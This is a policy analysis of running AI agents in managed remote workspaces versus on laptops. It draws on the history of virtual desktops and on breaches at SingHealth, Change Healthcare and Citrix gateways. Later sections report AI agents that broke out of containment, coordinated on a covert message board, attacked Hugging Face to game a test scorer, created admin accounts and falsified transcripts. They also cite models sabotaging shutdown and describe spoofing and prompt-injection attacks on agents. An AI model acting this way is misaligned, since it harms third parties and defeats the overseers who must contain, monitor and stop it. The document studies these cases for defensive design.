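If a bookkeeper uses a managed workspace only for work, its logs should contain less private material than the logs of a laptop on which the bookkeeper also books holidays and writes to a doctor. This privacy advantage is much smaller outside employment. A rule that sent everyone's personal agents to central workspaces would put their holiday bookings and messages to doctors in the central logs.

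### How to compare central and endpoint logs

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether central logs catch more harm than high-quality endpoint logs do. Li and colleagues tested a system that collects records from laptops, and Canale and Soulis compared methods of finding agents on one laptop. Neither study compared the same agents running on laptops and in remote environments.

A useful trial would give two groups of staff the same agents and tasks. One group's agents would run on managed laptops with EDR software and a collection program like Uber's, and the other's would run in managed workspaces with central logs. Researchers would plant the same attacks in both setups and give both security teams the same number of hours to find them. The researchers would then compare the share of attacks each team stopped before any damage, how long detection took, and false alarms per thousand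 sessions.

The researchers would need a way to count the harm that both teams missed. They could plant fake passwords and client lists that send an alert when somebody uses them. Some of the attacks should try to erase the agent's tracks, because central logs ought to do best against those. If central logs did better only on those attacks, an employer could reasonably ask whether sending laptop logs elsewhere more often would be cheaper than moving the agents.

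If researchers caught 67% of attacks with endpoint logs and 80% with central logs, the trial would need roughly 180 attacks in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference, whereas Li and colleagues had 42.

The comparison should also count harm from agents that staff run outside the approved system. A company could use central logs to catch more of the attacks inside the workspace and still end up worse off, if enough staff found the workspace annoying and used their own agents instead.

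For a rule covering a whole society, the trial would also need a test with a regulator. The researchers could stage an incident at a company, give the regulator the powers the proposed law would provide, and measure how long the regulator took to work out from the providers' logs what the agent had done.

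## What thin clients and virtual desktops did for security

For about fifty years, some employers have kept programs and files on central computers and given staff little more than a screen and keyboard. The users were clerks and nurses rather than agents, but their employers had many of the same hopes that NVIDIA has for its workspaces. Attackers have also had decades to find the weak points in these systems.

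### From terminals to cloud PCs

In the 1970s, an office worker who used a computer usually sat at a terminal connected to a mainframe. The terminal stored no files and ran no programs. Offices used terminals mainly because computers were too expensive to put on every desk, and security had little to do with it. When PCs became cheap enough in the 1980s, programs and files moved onto workers' PCs, and IT departments lost much of their control over both.

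Oracle and Sun tried to reverse this in 1996 with the network computer, a machine with no hard disk that loaded its programs from a server. They promoted it mainly as a cheap way to avoid Microsoft Windows. PCs soon fell below $1,000, and most buyers preferred them.

Citrix did better by keeping Windows. Its WinFrame software, released in 1995, let many people share one Windows server, each in a separate session. Virtual desktops (VDI) followed in the mid-2000s and gave each user a whole virtual machine in the data centre, as NVIDIA's design now does for each employee's agents. A virtual desktop can be persistent, keeping the user's changes, or non-persistent, discarding them when it restarts so that the user gets a fresh copy at the next login. Amazon began renting out cloud desktops in 2014, and Microsoft followed with its cloud PCs in 2021.

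### Stolen laptops, late patches and scattered files

By the 2000s, security had become a bigger part of the sales pitch for thin clients and virtual desktops. Staff lost laptops with confidential files on them, some PCs got security updates months after others, and few companies knew where all the copies of a client list were.

In May 2006, a burglar stole a laptop and an external drive containing personal details of about 26.5 million people from the home of a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee. A thin client would not have stored that data. But the White House budget office responded by telling agencies to encrypt their mobile computers and require a second proof of identity for remote access. Encryption removes most of the danger from a stolen laptop at little cost, so virtual desktops offer less of an advantage against laptop theft than they did in 2006.

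Virtual desktops also let an administrator update one master copy instead of thousands of machines, as Bill Barna of the consultancy Lawrence Associates points out in *VDI TCO Analysis for Office Worker Environments*, a 2010 cost study on Intel's website. But companies can automate updates on PCs too. Tom Pisello, one of the experts who reviewed Barna's figures, thought that virtual desktops could help standardise and secure a badly managed set of PCs, but that the best-run companies had already made most of the available savings. Similarly, an employer whose laptops are already well managed probably has less to gain from moving agents off them.

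Keeping data in one place makes it easier to guard, but one intruder can then take more of it. A bank in Barna's study moved customers' identity information from its branches to its headquarters. This kept the records from thieves who broke into a branch, but a hacker who got into headquarters might get every customer's information.

It would be hard to judge fairly how these effects balance by comparing breach rates. Hospitals and banks often choose virtual desktops because they have a lot to lose, and attackers target them for much the same reason, so a simple comparison could make virtual desktops look dangerous even if they helped. Claims from companies that sell thin clients, such as Dell, also deserve some skepticism.

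### Malware on a desktop that resets itself

The security benefit that advocates most often claim for non-persistent desktops is that a restart wipes out any malware. Wiggenhorn (2017) argues in *Busting the Non-Persistent VDI Security Myth!* that this hardly matters. He had spent much of his career helping US government agencies install virtual desktops. By then he worked for Bromium, which sold software for isolating individual programs, and his article ends by recommending Bromium's product. HP later bought Bromium and now hosts the article, but it also sells thin clients, so it has a commercial interest in both approaches.

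Wiggenhorn argues that an attacker who gets into a desktop in the morning has the rest of an eight-hour working day, and needs only minutes to steal passwords or start encrypting shared files. The malware may also survive the restart. His company had repeatedly seen it hide in a user's roaming profile (personal settings that follow the user between desktops) or on a shared drive, and reload at the next login. A note that an attacker plants in an agent's memory can survive a rebuild in the same way.

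An attacker may even find it easier to reach other machines from a virtual desktop, because it is already inside the data centre and often has a fast connection to important servers. Stolen data can also be harder to trace when users get a different desktop each day. Wiggenhorn adds that many virtual desktops run outdated software, because administrators worry that an update will disrupt everyone's work. This doesn't contradict Barna, because a single shared copy is easy to update, but a bad update to it affects everyone.

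Wiggenhorn accepts that virtual desktops help against physical theft and can improve security when a company deploys them properly. He says careful account management and dividing up the network would stop attackers from spreading, but thinks this only makes virtual desktops as secure as physical ones. He gives no infection counts for either kind of desktop, so his claim that virtual desktops may be "even more susceptible" is a practitioner's judgement. His explanation of how attackers spread is easier to check, because a government inquiry later examined a similar case.

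### The SingHealth breach

SingHealth is a group of public hospitals and clinics in Singapore. In 2018, its staff opened patient records through Citrix servers, which connected the ordinary computers on their desks to the patient database. A separate public company, Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS), ran the system and was responsible for its security.

After attackers stole data on almost 1.5 million patients, the government convened a Committee of Inquiry. MDDI's *Public Report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019), a notice from Singapore's digital ministry, lists its four members: a retired judge as chairman, the chairman of a cybersecurity company, a healthcare executive and a trade union official. The committee held 22 days of hearings and heard 37 witnesses. The legal blog post *Singapore Population-scale Data Breach* (2019) reproduces the summary of its 454-page public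 report, which gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 23 August 2017 | The attacker infects ordinary workstations, most likely through phishing |
| December 2017 to June 2018 | After lying dormant for months, the attacker spreads through the network and takes over administrator accounts and Citrix servers |
| From May 2018 | The attacker logs in to the Citrix servers remotely and tries to get into the patient database, without success |
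| 11 June | IT administrators notice unauthorised logins and failed attempts to reach the database; they see more on 12, 13 and 26 June |
| 26 June | The attacker obtains a working login for the database |
| 27 June to 4 July | The attacker copies patient records |
| 4 July | An administrator notices suspicious queries, and colleagues help to block them |
| 9 and 10 July | IHiS's senior management learns of the attack, followed by the national Cyber Security Agency |
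| 20 July | After more malicious activity the day before, SingHealth cuts its staff's computers off from the internet and the government announces the breach |

The stolen records included names, addresses, identity numbers and dates of birth. For about 159,000 patients, the attacker also took records of the medicines they had received as outpatients. The attacker repeatedly looked up the prime minister's data, which seems to have been the main target.

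The attackers got in through the workstations. Keeping patient records off these machines did not protect the records, because staff used them both for email and the web and for logging in to the Citrix servers. Replacing the workstations with thin clients would have removed that entry point, but staff would still have needed to read email, and reading it on a virtual desktop would have brought the phishing message into the data centre.

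The attacker then reached the records through the Citrix servers. IHiS had kept a network connection open between these servers and the patient database for administrative tools and some custom programs, but the committee found that the connection wasn't necessary. Administrators were supposed to use a second proof of identity to log in to the servers, but other ways of logging in didn't require one. The attacker probably got the database login through a coding flaw in the records software. Security testers had found several problems in early 2017, including weak administrator passwords, and IHiS had not fixed them all. The breach supports Wiggenhorn's warning about what an intruder can reach from inside a data centre.

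Central administration did help people see the attack. IHiS's administrators noticed the strange logins 16 days before the first records left, and the committee praised their vigilance. But the administrators didn't understand what they were seeing and had no procedure for reporting it. The manager responsible for handling incidents delayed telling senior management because he expected it to put more pressure on his team. About three weeks after the strange logins were noticed, an administrator spotted the attacker's database queries. The team blocked them that day, and the attacker never successfully queried the database again, but records had already been taken.

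The committee concluded that the attacker was highly skilled but that the theft was "not inevitable". It recommended monitoring patient databases in real time and requiring a second proof of identity for all administrative work. It also asked the health sector to weigh cutting staff computers off from the internet against running the browser in an isolated environment, either of which would keep web browsing away from internal systems. NVIDIA's two kinds of workspace make a similar separation.

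Someone also has to check on whoever runs the central system. In MDDI's *Government's response to the report of the COI* (2019), the minister told Parliament that SingHealth had no management view of its own cybersecurity risks and depended entirely on IHiS. Singapore's privacy regulator fined IHiS S$750,000 and SingHealth S$250,000. In its *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack*, the health ministry (MOH) accepted that IHiS had left servers poorly secured and passwords weak. A small firm that rents a workspace for its agents could easily end up in SingHealth's position, responsible for the data but unable to judge whether its supplier is protecting it.

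### Change Healthcare and a portal with one lock

In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare without needing to infect a workstation. Change, which belongs to UnitedHealth Group, handles claims and payments for American pharmacies, doctors and insurers. UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024) that on 12 February the criminals used stolen credentials to log in to a Citrix portal, which staff used to reach their desktops remotely. The portal did not require multi-factor authentication. The criminals moved through Change's systems, copied data and, nine days after they got in, launched ransomware.

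According to the Nebraska Attorney General, who has sued over the breach, the credentials belonged to a low-level customer support employee. Somebody had posted them the day before in a Telegram group known for selling stolen logins. Nebraska also alleges that the hacker then created accounts with administrator powers.

A password for an ordinary office PC is of limited use to a stranger, who would normally also need to reach the PC. The portal was meant to let staff work from anywhere, so the attacker could also get in from anywhere with just the password. Requiring a code from the employee's phone would probably have stopped this attack at the first step. Eighteen years earlier, the White House budget office had urged federal agencies to take this precaution.

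PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data* reports that UnitedHealth eventually put the number of people affected at about 192.7 million. That is more than half the population of the United States. Remote desktops are only partly to blame for this number, and for the 1.5 million in Singapore, because Change and SingHealth would have kept large central databases whatever devices their staff used. The remote access systems gave the attackers a way towards data that was already in one place.

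When the ransomware struck, UnitedHealth didn't know how the attackers had got in, so it disconnected Change's data centres. Witty, who was defending the company before Congress, said there was no evidence that the attack spread beyond Change. The decision still seems sensible, but it was very expensive. Pharmacies had trouble submitting claims and some doctors struggled to pay their staff. By late April, UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to healthcare providers, and ten weeks after the attack Change was still processing only about 86% of its usual payments.

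The operator of a managed workspace controls the data centre and can cut off an attack quickly. But an operator who doesn't know which part to cut off may have to shut down the whole data centre. If most of a country's agents ran in a few companies' data centres, such a shutdown would interrupt the work of many people whose agents had no part in the attack.

### Flaws in Citrix's gateways

A second proof of identity can't help much if the gateway leaks login data. Many organisations put a Citrix device called a NetScaler at the edge of their network to give staff access to virtual desktops and other internal systems. In October 2023, Citrix fixed a NetScaler flaw that became known as Citrix Bleed. An attacker could send the device a specially written request and get back a piece of its memory, which sometimes held session tokens, the data that proves a user has already logged in. With a stolen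 token, the attacker could take over the user's session without a password or a code from a phone.

Attackers had been using the flaw since August, before Citrix knew about it. Installing the fix didn't cancel tokens the attackers had already stolen, so administrators also had to end every open session. Comcast, the American cable company, said intruders used the flaw to get into its systems in the week after the fix came out. They took data on nearly 36 million customers. Boeing reported that a ransomware gang had used the flaw to break into its parts business.

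A similar flaw appeared in June 2025, and researchers named it CitrixBleed 2. After confirming attacks, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave federal agencies one day to fix it. In July, the Dutch public prosecution service disconnected its systems from the internet because of a suspected attack through another NetScaler flaw, and took weeks to reconnect them.

These flaws were in the gateway that users connect through. They don't show that anyone broke out of a virtual desktop, and organisations also use NetScalers for systems unrelated to desktops. But remote staff need some kind of gateway, and attackers who find a flaw in a popular one can use it against thousands of organisations within days. NVIDIA's access broker and the login pages of the cloud services that host agents have the same role. An employer comparing laptops with remote workspaces should include the risk of a gateway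 flaw, which would be much smaller if the agents ran on laptops and nobody needed to reach them from outside.

### Why most office workers kept their PCs

In 2009, the research firm Gartner predicted that the number of hosted virtual desktops would grow from about half a million to 49 million by 2013. Actual growth fell short of that. Thin clients continued to sell a few million units a year, compared with around 300 million PCs. Thin-client sales somewhat understate the use of virtual desktops, since many people open one from an ordinary PC, but virtual desktops remained a minority choice.

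Barna's study helps explain why. His firm surveyed 105 American organisations by phone, each with at least 500 virtual desktop users, and spent two weeks measuring costs at each of four others. In January 2010, a panel of experts used this material to estimate costs for a well-run company with 2,500 office workers. They estimated that the direct cost of a virtual desktop was 9% higher than that of a PC with Windows XP, and 11% higher with Windows 7.

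A thin client and its display cost $450 and lasted seven years, or about $64 a year. A PC and display cost $750 and lasted four, or about $188 a year. Even after paying for servers and storage, the company spent 32% less on hardware with virtual desktops. But it spent 64% more on software, because it needed nearly all the licences it would have bought for PCs, plus those for the virtual desktop system. Labour costs were about the same, because support staff visited desks less often but more expensive engineers spent longer keeping the central system running.

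The study has obvious weaknesses. Intel, which hosts it, sells chips for PCs. Barna's team did regular work for Microsoft, and the text at one point presents Microsoft's recommendations as its own. None of the four organisations used Windows 7, so the 11% is a projection the panel made after a briefing from Microsoft. One panel member had the opposite interest, as the head of a company that installed virtual desktops. The study is also nearly seventeen years old, and hardware and licensing have changed since, so its explanation of where the money goes is more useful now than its percentages.

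Users' complaints may have mattered as much as cost. At two of the four organisations, staff spent a lot of time on jobs that would be routine on a PC, such as adding a printer or moving a document with a USB stick, and often asked colleagues for help. Managers expected this to improve as the systems settled down. The panel couldn't agree on a figure for the lost time. Barna thought virtual desktop users would spend 10 to 20% longer on this kind of self-help than PC users, who already spent 40 to 100 hours a year on it. That would add 4 to 20 hours a year per person.

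Delay was a related problem. The server drew each screen change and sent it over the network, so video and graphics performed poorly unless the company paid for better equipment. Employees also started work at about the same time, so the company had to buy enough servers for nine in the morning, and many of them sat idle at night. If the network failed, virtual desktops were unusable, while someone with a PC could still work on a spreadsheet.

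Virtual desktops worked well for some groups. Nurses at five hospitals used them around the clock at shared stations to run a few simple programs, and the system was cheaper than PCs and good enough for the work. A retailer gave them to overseas software developers to avoid shipping them computers. Barna recommended virtual desktops for shift workers and contractors, and some of the organisations he studied paid substantially more for them because they wanted the security or flexibility.

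### An agent in the office worker's place

An agent has more in common with these contractors than with a full-time office worker. It often needs only a few tools, and the company using it has good reason not to give it full access to a laptop. Most agents also don't need a screen, so they avoid the delay and graphics problems that annoyed people. They can wait to run until the evening, when servers are idle. Barna's panel allowed each office worker a gigabyte of memory and a sixth of a processor core. The agent loop in the *Nexus* test used less than a tenth of that memory, although an agent that runs large programs would need much more.

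So the failure of virtual desktops to replace PCs is weak evidence that employers will reject remote workspaces for agents. The bookkeeper may never notice how slowly the agent's desktop responds. The complaints about printers and USB sticks are more relevant, because an agent in a data centre also has trouble reaching things on or near the user's desk.

The cost depends on how long the agents work. Microsoft's cloud PCs for agents cost $0.40 an hour each on demand. At that price, an agent that ran day and night would cost about $3,500 a year, excluding other licences, and one that worked for an hour each weekday would cost about $100.

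The security record is harder to apply to agents. A virtual desktop sends the user's device only a picture of the data. If the employer also turns off copying and printing, a dishonest clerk can read the client list but can take away only what they write down or photograph. This protection has been one of the best reasons to give virtual desktops to contractors, but it does not restrain an agent inside the data centre, which has the list as text and can copy all of it.

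Employers bought virtual desktops because they distrusted the device on the desk and trusted the machines in the data centre. With a remote agent, the program they distrust runs in the data centre. The closest parallel in the SingHealth case is therefore the Citrix server after the attacker had taken it over. At that stage, the database login kept the attacker away from patients' records for several weeks. An employer planning agent workspaces can apply this lesson by removing every network connection an agent doesn't need and having each database authenticate all requests, including internal ones.

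An agent also has to work when nobody is there to approve a login. A clerk who logs in from a new place can confirm the login on a phone, but an agent working overnight can't, so its employer has to give it credentials that work without a person. Change Healthcare's attackers got in with credentials like that, which is another reason to keep an agent's credentials short-lived and narrow. Unusual activity is also harder to recognise. SingHealth's administrators became suspicious because they saw logins that no colleague should have been making, but an agent running long series of database queries in the middle of the night may be doing exactly what its employer asked.

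The largest difference is that the agent itself may test the boundary. Nurses don't usually check whether the server behind their screen has an open connection to the patient database. At SingHealth, a skilled attacker took about ten months to get from the first infected workstation to the records. An agent that can write and run code starts on the inside, and might find such a connection while looking for a quicker way to finish an ordinary task. Virtual desktops have kept millions of office workers' sessions separate for years, but hardly any of those workers were trying to break out.

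## Whether remote environments contain agents and allow them to be stopped

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a remote environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had built the environment to isolate the agents and administered it itself. The case for managed workspaces depends on containing agents and stopping them in time, and OpenAI did neither in this incident.

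### How the agents got out

OpenAI tested how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal research model trained to be unusually persistent. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to write a working attack on a program. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it puts on its products, because those would have hidden the models' full abilities.

Each agent worked in its own container with no direct internet access, but could install software through a shared internal service that held copies of public packages. In May, agents in earlier training runs started leaving notes for one another on this service. In July, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. One of them had already broken out of its container into the surrounding virtual machine and tried to connect from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection,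 so the agent went through the shared service instead.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

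The agents' attack on Hugging Face seems to have started with impossible tasks. In OpenAI's tests, no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because it would help the group. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the rest.

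OpenAI had isolated each agent separately. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. An employer that gives each agent its own workspace has the same weakness if the workspaces share any service that agents can write to.

### Who noticed, and when

The dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's disclosure.

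| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The agents' activity has crashed the shared service; responders find that someone has taken it over, and take it offline |
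| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face and starts shutting the test down |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself when a system that uses language models to sort security alerts flagged it, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff then revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, without knowing whose agents were involved or which model the agents used. Staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Staff then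 switched to an open-weight model on their own hardware.

OpenAI made the connection four days after that disclosure and a week after the intrusion ended. It had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

OpenAI had monitoring tools and could have ended the test at any time. Its staff found the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not see its significance. Stopping the test in June might well have prevented the attack two weeks later. SingHealth's administrators had similar trouble recognising the significance of the strange logins they noticed in 2018.

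By July there was much less time to act. Once the agents could run commands on a Hugging Face server, they took less than 13 hours to gain high-level access to several groups of machines. They began on a Saturday afternoon, so a security team working office hours would have returned long after the agents had finished.

OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI is judging with hindsight, and AISI has found that newer models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down.

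Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation, so we have only the company's word for what its staff knew and decided.

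The two reports also seem to differ on whether agents altered the records of what they did. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the transcript, making it look as if the agents had run different commands. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The investigators and OpenAI may have examined different records. If so, the disagreement supports the advice to keep logs where an agent can't reach them.

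### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet through another company's test environment without having to break out of it, then gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic says a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, although they had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. The tests also ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems around them were real.

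Anthropic discovered the incidents by searching old transcripts. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the first search covered 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million and found no others. Keeping the transcripts allowed Anthropic to find the incidents later, but it didn't help the organisations while the incidents were happening.

In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The test is therefore evidence about how the model behaves but provides little evidence about whether boundaries hold, although it is sometimes grouped with the cases above.

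For most employers, a misconfiguration is more likely than a previously unknown flaw. An administrator might open a connection for one project and forget to close it. A sensible precaution would be to have a harmless program try to reach a forbidden address from inside each new workspace, and to start the agent only if the attempt fails. OpenAI plans to go further by having its own models regularly attack its research environments to look for gaps.

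### What this means for an ordinary workspace

Unlike the agents in ExploitGym, the bookkeeper's agent has not been asked to attack anything, and it runs with the provider's safeguards on. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models using the instructions and software it supplies with Codex compromised systems outside their task less than 1% as often as they did in a simpler research setup. OpenAI also found that the second model it uses to review risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the transcripts it tested.

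These results are encouraging about the models' behavior, but they don't strengthen the boundary. An invoice containing malicious instructions could still lead a well-behaved agent to do harm. A hundredfold reduction also helps less when a provider runs a hundred times as many sessions. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

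Most companies would struggle to build a stronger environment than OpenAI's, which had no direct internet access and a security team watching it. A small firm that set up its own workspace would probably leave more security gaps.

But some of the evidence favours NVIDIA's design. OpenAI reports that agents broke through containers and shared services, but does not report that they broke through the hypervisor, which separates one virtual machine from another. After the incident, OpenAI required every workload in that research environment to run in a small virtual machine, which NVIDIA also recommends. Isolation between customers seems to have held too. The agents took over one customer's container at Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack, but Modal says that its platform and the isolation between its customers were not compromised.

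The incident is also a weak argument for using laptops. On a laptop, the same agents would have had internet access from the start, and investigators might have had no central record. But, as with virtual desktops, running inside the data centre put the agents close to valuable targets. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, including access tokens for the service that stores its secrets.

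### Credentials stored in one place

OpenAI designed many of its research workloads to use the same credential for the shared package service. In June, agents used that credential as a first step towards administrator access. OpenAI stopped giving it to new workloads only in early July, after the service had crashed.

A cloud service can create a similar danger by storing many customers' credentials together. Salesloft, a sales-software company, ran a website chatbot called Drift. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their client records, so Salesloft held an access token for each of them. In August 2025, attackers used the stolen tokens to copy data from the customers' Salesforce accounts over about ten days. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations might be affected. The victims included Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler,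 which all sell security products.

Salesloft and Salesforce responded by revoking every Drift token. This cut off the attackers, but also every customer using Drift legitimately. Okta, which makes login software, said the attackers had tried its token too. They failed because Okta's Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved IP addresses.

A company that hosts agents for thousands of firms may similarly hold the credentials for their mailboxes and accounting systems. A credential proxy keeps those credentials from the agent, but it also gives an attacker one place to steal them all. The host can reduce the damage by encrypting each customer's credentials separately and making them expire quickly, and customers can copy Okta's precaution. An employer that runs its own proxy puts only its own credentials at risk, but freelancers and small firms would usually have to trust a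 host.

### Six places to halt an agent

If an agent gets past a boundary, someone has to stop it. In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Perez (2026) identifies at least six sites at which someone can halt an agentic system. He argues that the idea of a single "kill switch" is misleading because different organisations control different sites.

| Where the halt applies | What it does | What it can leave behind | Who usually controls it |
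|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ends new output | Instructions the model has already issued | Model provider |
| Connections to tools and services | Blocks a particular tool | A program that retries or finds another tool | The organisation using the agent |
| The server running the agent's program | Ends the agent loop there | The chance to start the program elsewhere | That organisation or its cloud host |
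| The servers running the model | Ends answers to requests | The agent's program, with actions already under way | Model provider |
| The computing chips | Withholds processing power | Chips already in use, because export controls cover only their acquisition | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Turns off local equipment | Effects elsewhere, and possibly damaged logs | Utility or data centre |

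An employer with a managed workspace controls the agent's connections and the server running its program. NVIDIA's kill switch turns off that server. If the agent runs on the bookkeeper's laptop, the employer can still block its connections to company services, but may have to wait until the laptop is online to stop the program. With a fully local agent, the user also controls the model and the chips, so outsiders can intervene only at the services the agent uses.

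In OpenAI's incident, responders also targeted the agents' communication channel, disabling 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. If responders had stopped only one agent, the others could still have read what it had learned.

### Why revoking a credential works, and when it doesn't

Some models resist being stopped. Perez cites experiments in which certain models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even after researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. Most of them became more likely to resist when that instruction was in the system prompt, which is supposed to carry more weight than a user's message. These situations were artificial, and the figure for resisting shutdown was about 16% in a benchmark built from realistic, harmless ones.

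However, a model can act only through the ordinary program that carries out its requests. If an administrator revokes the credential that this program uses to send the bookkeeper's email, the mail service will refuse the program's requests, even if the model outputs more requests to send messages or text saying that the administrator has made a mistake. Perez writes that conventional measures stop conventional software "whatever the model produces".

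Revoking a credential stops an agent only if the service checks the credential each time and the agent has no other way to access the service. It also fails if the agent can issue credentials to itself. OpenAI's agents created 22 administrator accounts, which responders had to find and remove. Agents also obtained a key for signing new credentials and left it where others could find it. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found the key and used it to regain administrator access. For revocation to be reliable, agents must have no access to the system that issues credentials.

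Agents can also be too easy to stop. In a case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. A company therefore has to check who is giving a stop command.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also studied past incidents. He took 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify each one. After he excluded reports in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 incidents remained.

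In 972 of them, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Perez didn't count a company withdrawing a product as a stop if the harm was already complete. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from an automatic cutoff inside the system. Institutions made the rest, for example when a company withdrew a product or a regulator suspended a permit.

Perez found 35 incidents involving agentic systems in which a stop was possible in principle but did not exist. In 30 of them, the missing element was the technical capacity to stop the system, whereas for most other kinds of AI it was usually legal authority. A managed workspace provides some of this technical capacity, but the incidents offer only limited support for remote execution because just six of the 30 involved software agents. Most of the others involved vehicles and robots, which can't be moved to a data centre.

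His figures also imply, though he doesn't emphasise it, that in 47 of the 120 incidents with agentic systems, someone could have stopped the system and nobody did. Of the rest, a stop occurred in 38 and no means of stopping existed in 35. OpenAI's decision on 27 June was a failure of the first kind, and a better kill switch would not have prevented it.

The coding is uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Perez resolved disagreements with rules he had set in advance, and decided the disputed cases involving agentic systems himself. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. This shows that two models from rival companies can make the same mistake, but it doesn't give an overall error rate, because he chose difficult cases.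 The models were least reliable at judging how autonomous a system was, which weakens the results for agents in particular.

The database collects things that went wrong, so it would rarely include an agent that somebody stopped in time. The 80% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often stops fail in general. Perez also used a copy of the database from May 2026, before the Hugging Face incident. Only two of his cases involved a system that resisted being stopped.

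### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly a central stop can work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a news report that Perez cites.

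Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a known way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic called the method narrow and said nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a filter that blocked the method and restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. Users who had done nothing wrong lost access to the models for up to 19 days.

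The withdrawal affected agents that used these models equally, whether the agents ran on a laptop or in a data centre. So a government that mainly wants to quickly stop agents that use a particular hosted model doesn't need a rule about where the agents run.

The order covered everyone because Anthropic lacked the information to apply it more narrowly. An employer with managed workspaces knows which employee each agent belongs to and can stop one agent without affecting the others. A company hosting agents for the public could do this only if it collected more details about its customers. Supporters of a general rule would therefore have to choose between more intrusive records and less targeted stops.

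### Unfinished work and surviving copies

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent is paying forty invoices when an administrator switches off its virtual machine. The bank has made 23 payments, but the spreadsheet lists only 22 because the agent had not yet entered the 23rd. If the bookkeeper starts a new agent from a clean image and tells it to finish the job, it may pay one supplier twice.

Perez compares this problem to shutting down a chemical plant, which operators have to do in a set order because an abrupt stop can cause the accident they are trying to prevent. None of the laws he surveyed sets out such an order for AI. For the bookkeeper's agent, an administrator could first revoke the credential for making payments, let the program record the results of payments already sent, then copy the logs and turn off the machine. Someone should then check the bank and the mail service for anything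 the agent had scheduled. If the agent is sending the client list to a stranger, the administrator should skip most of these steps and cut the connection at once.

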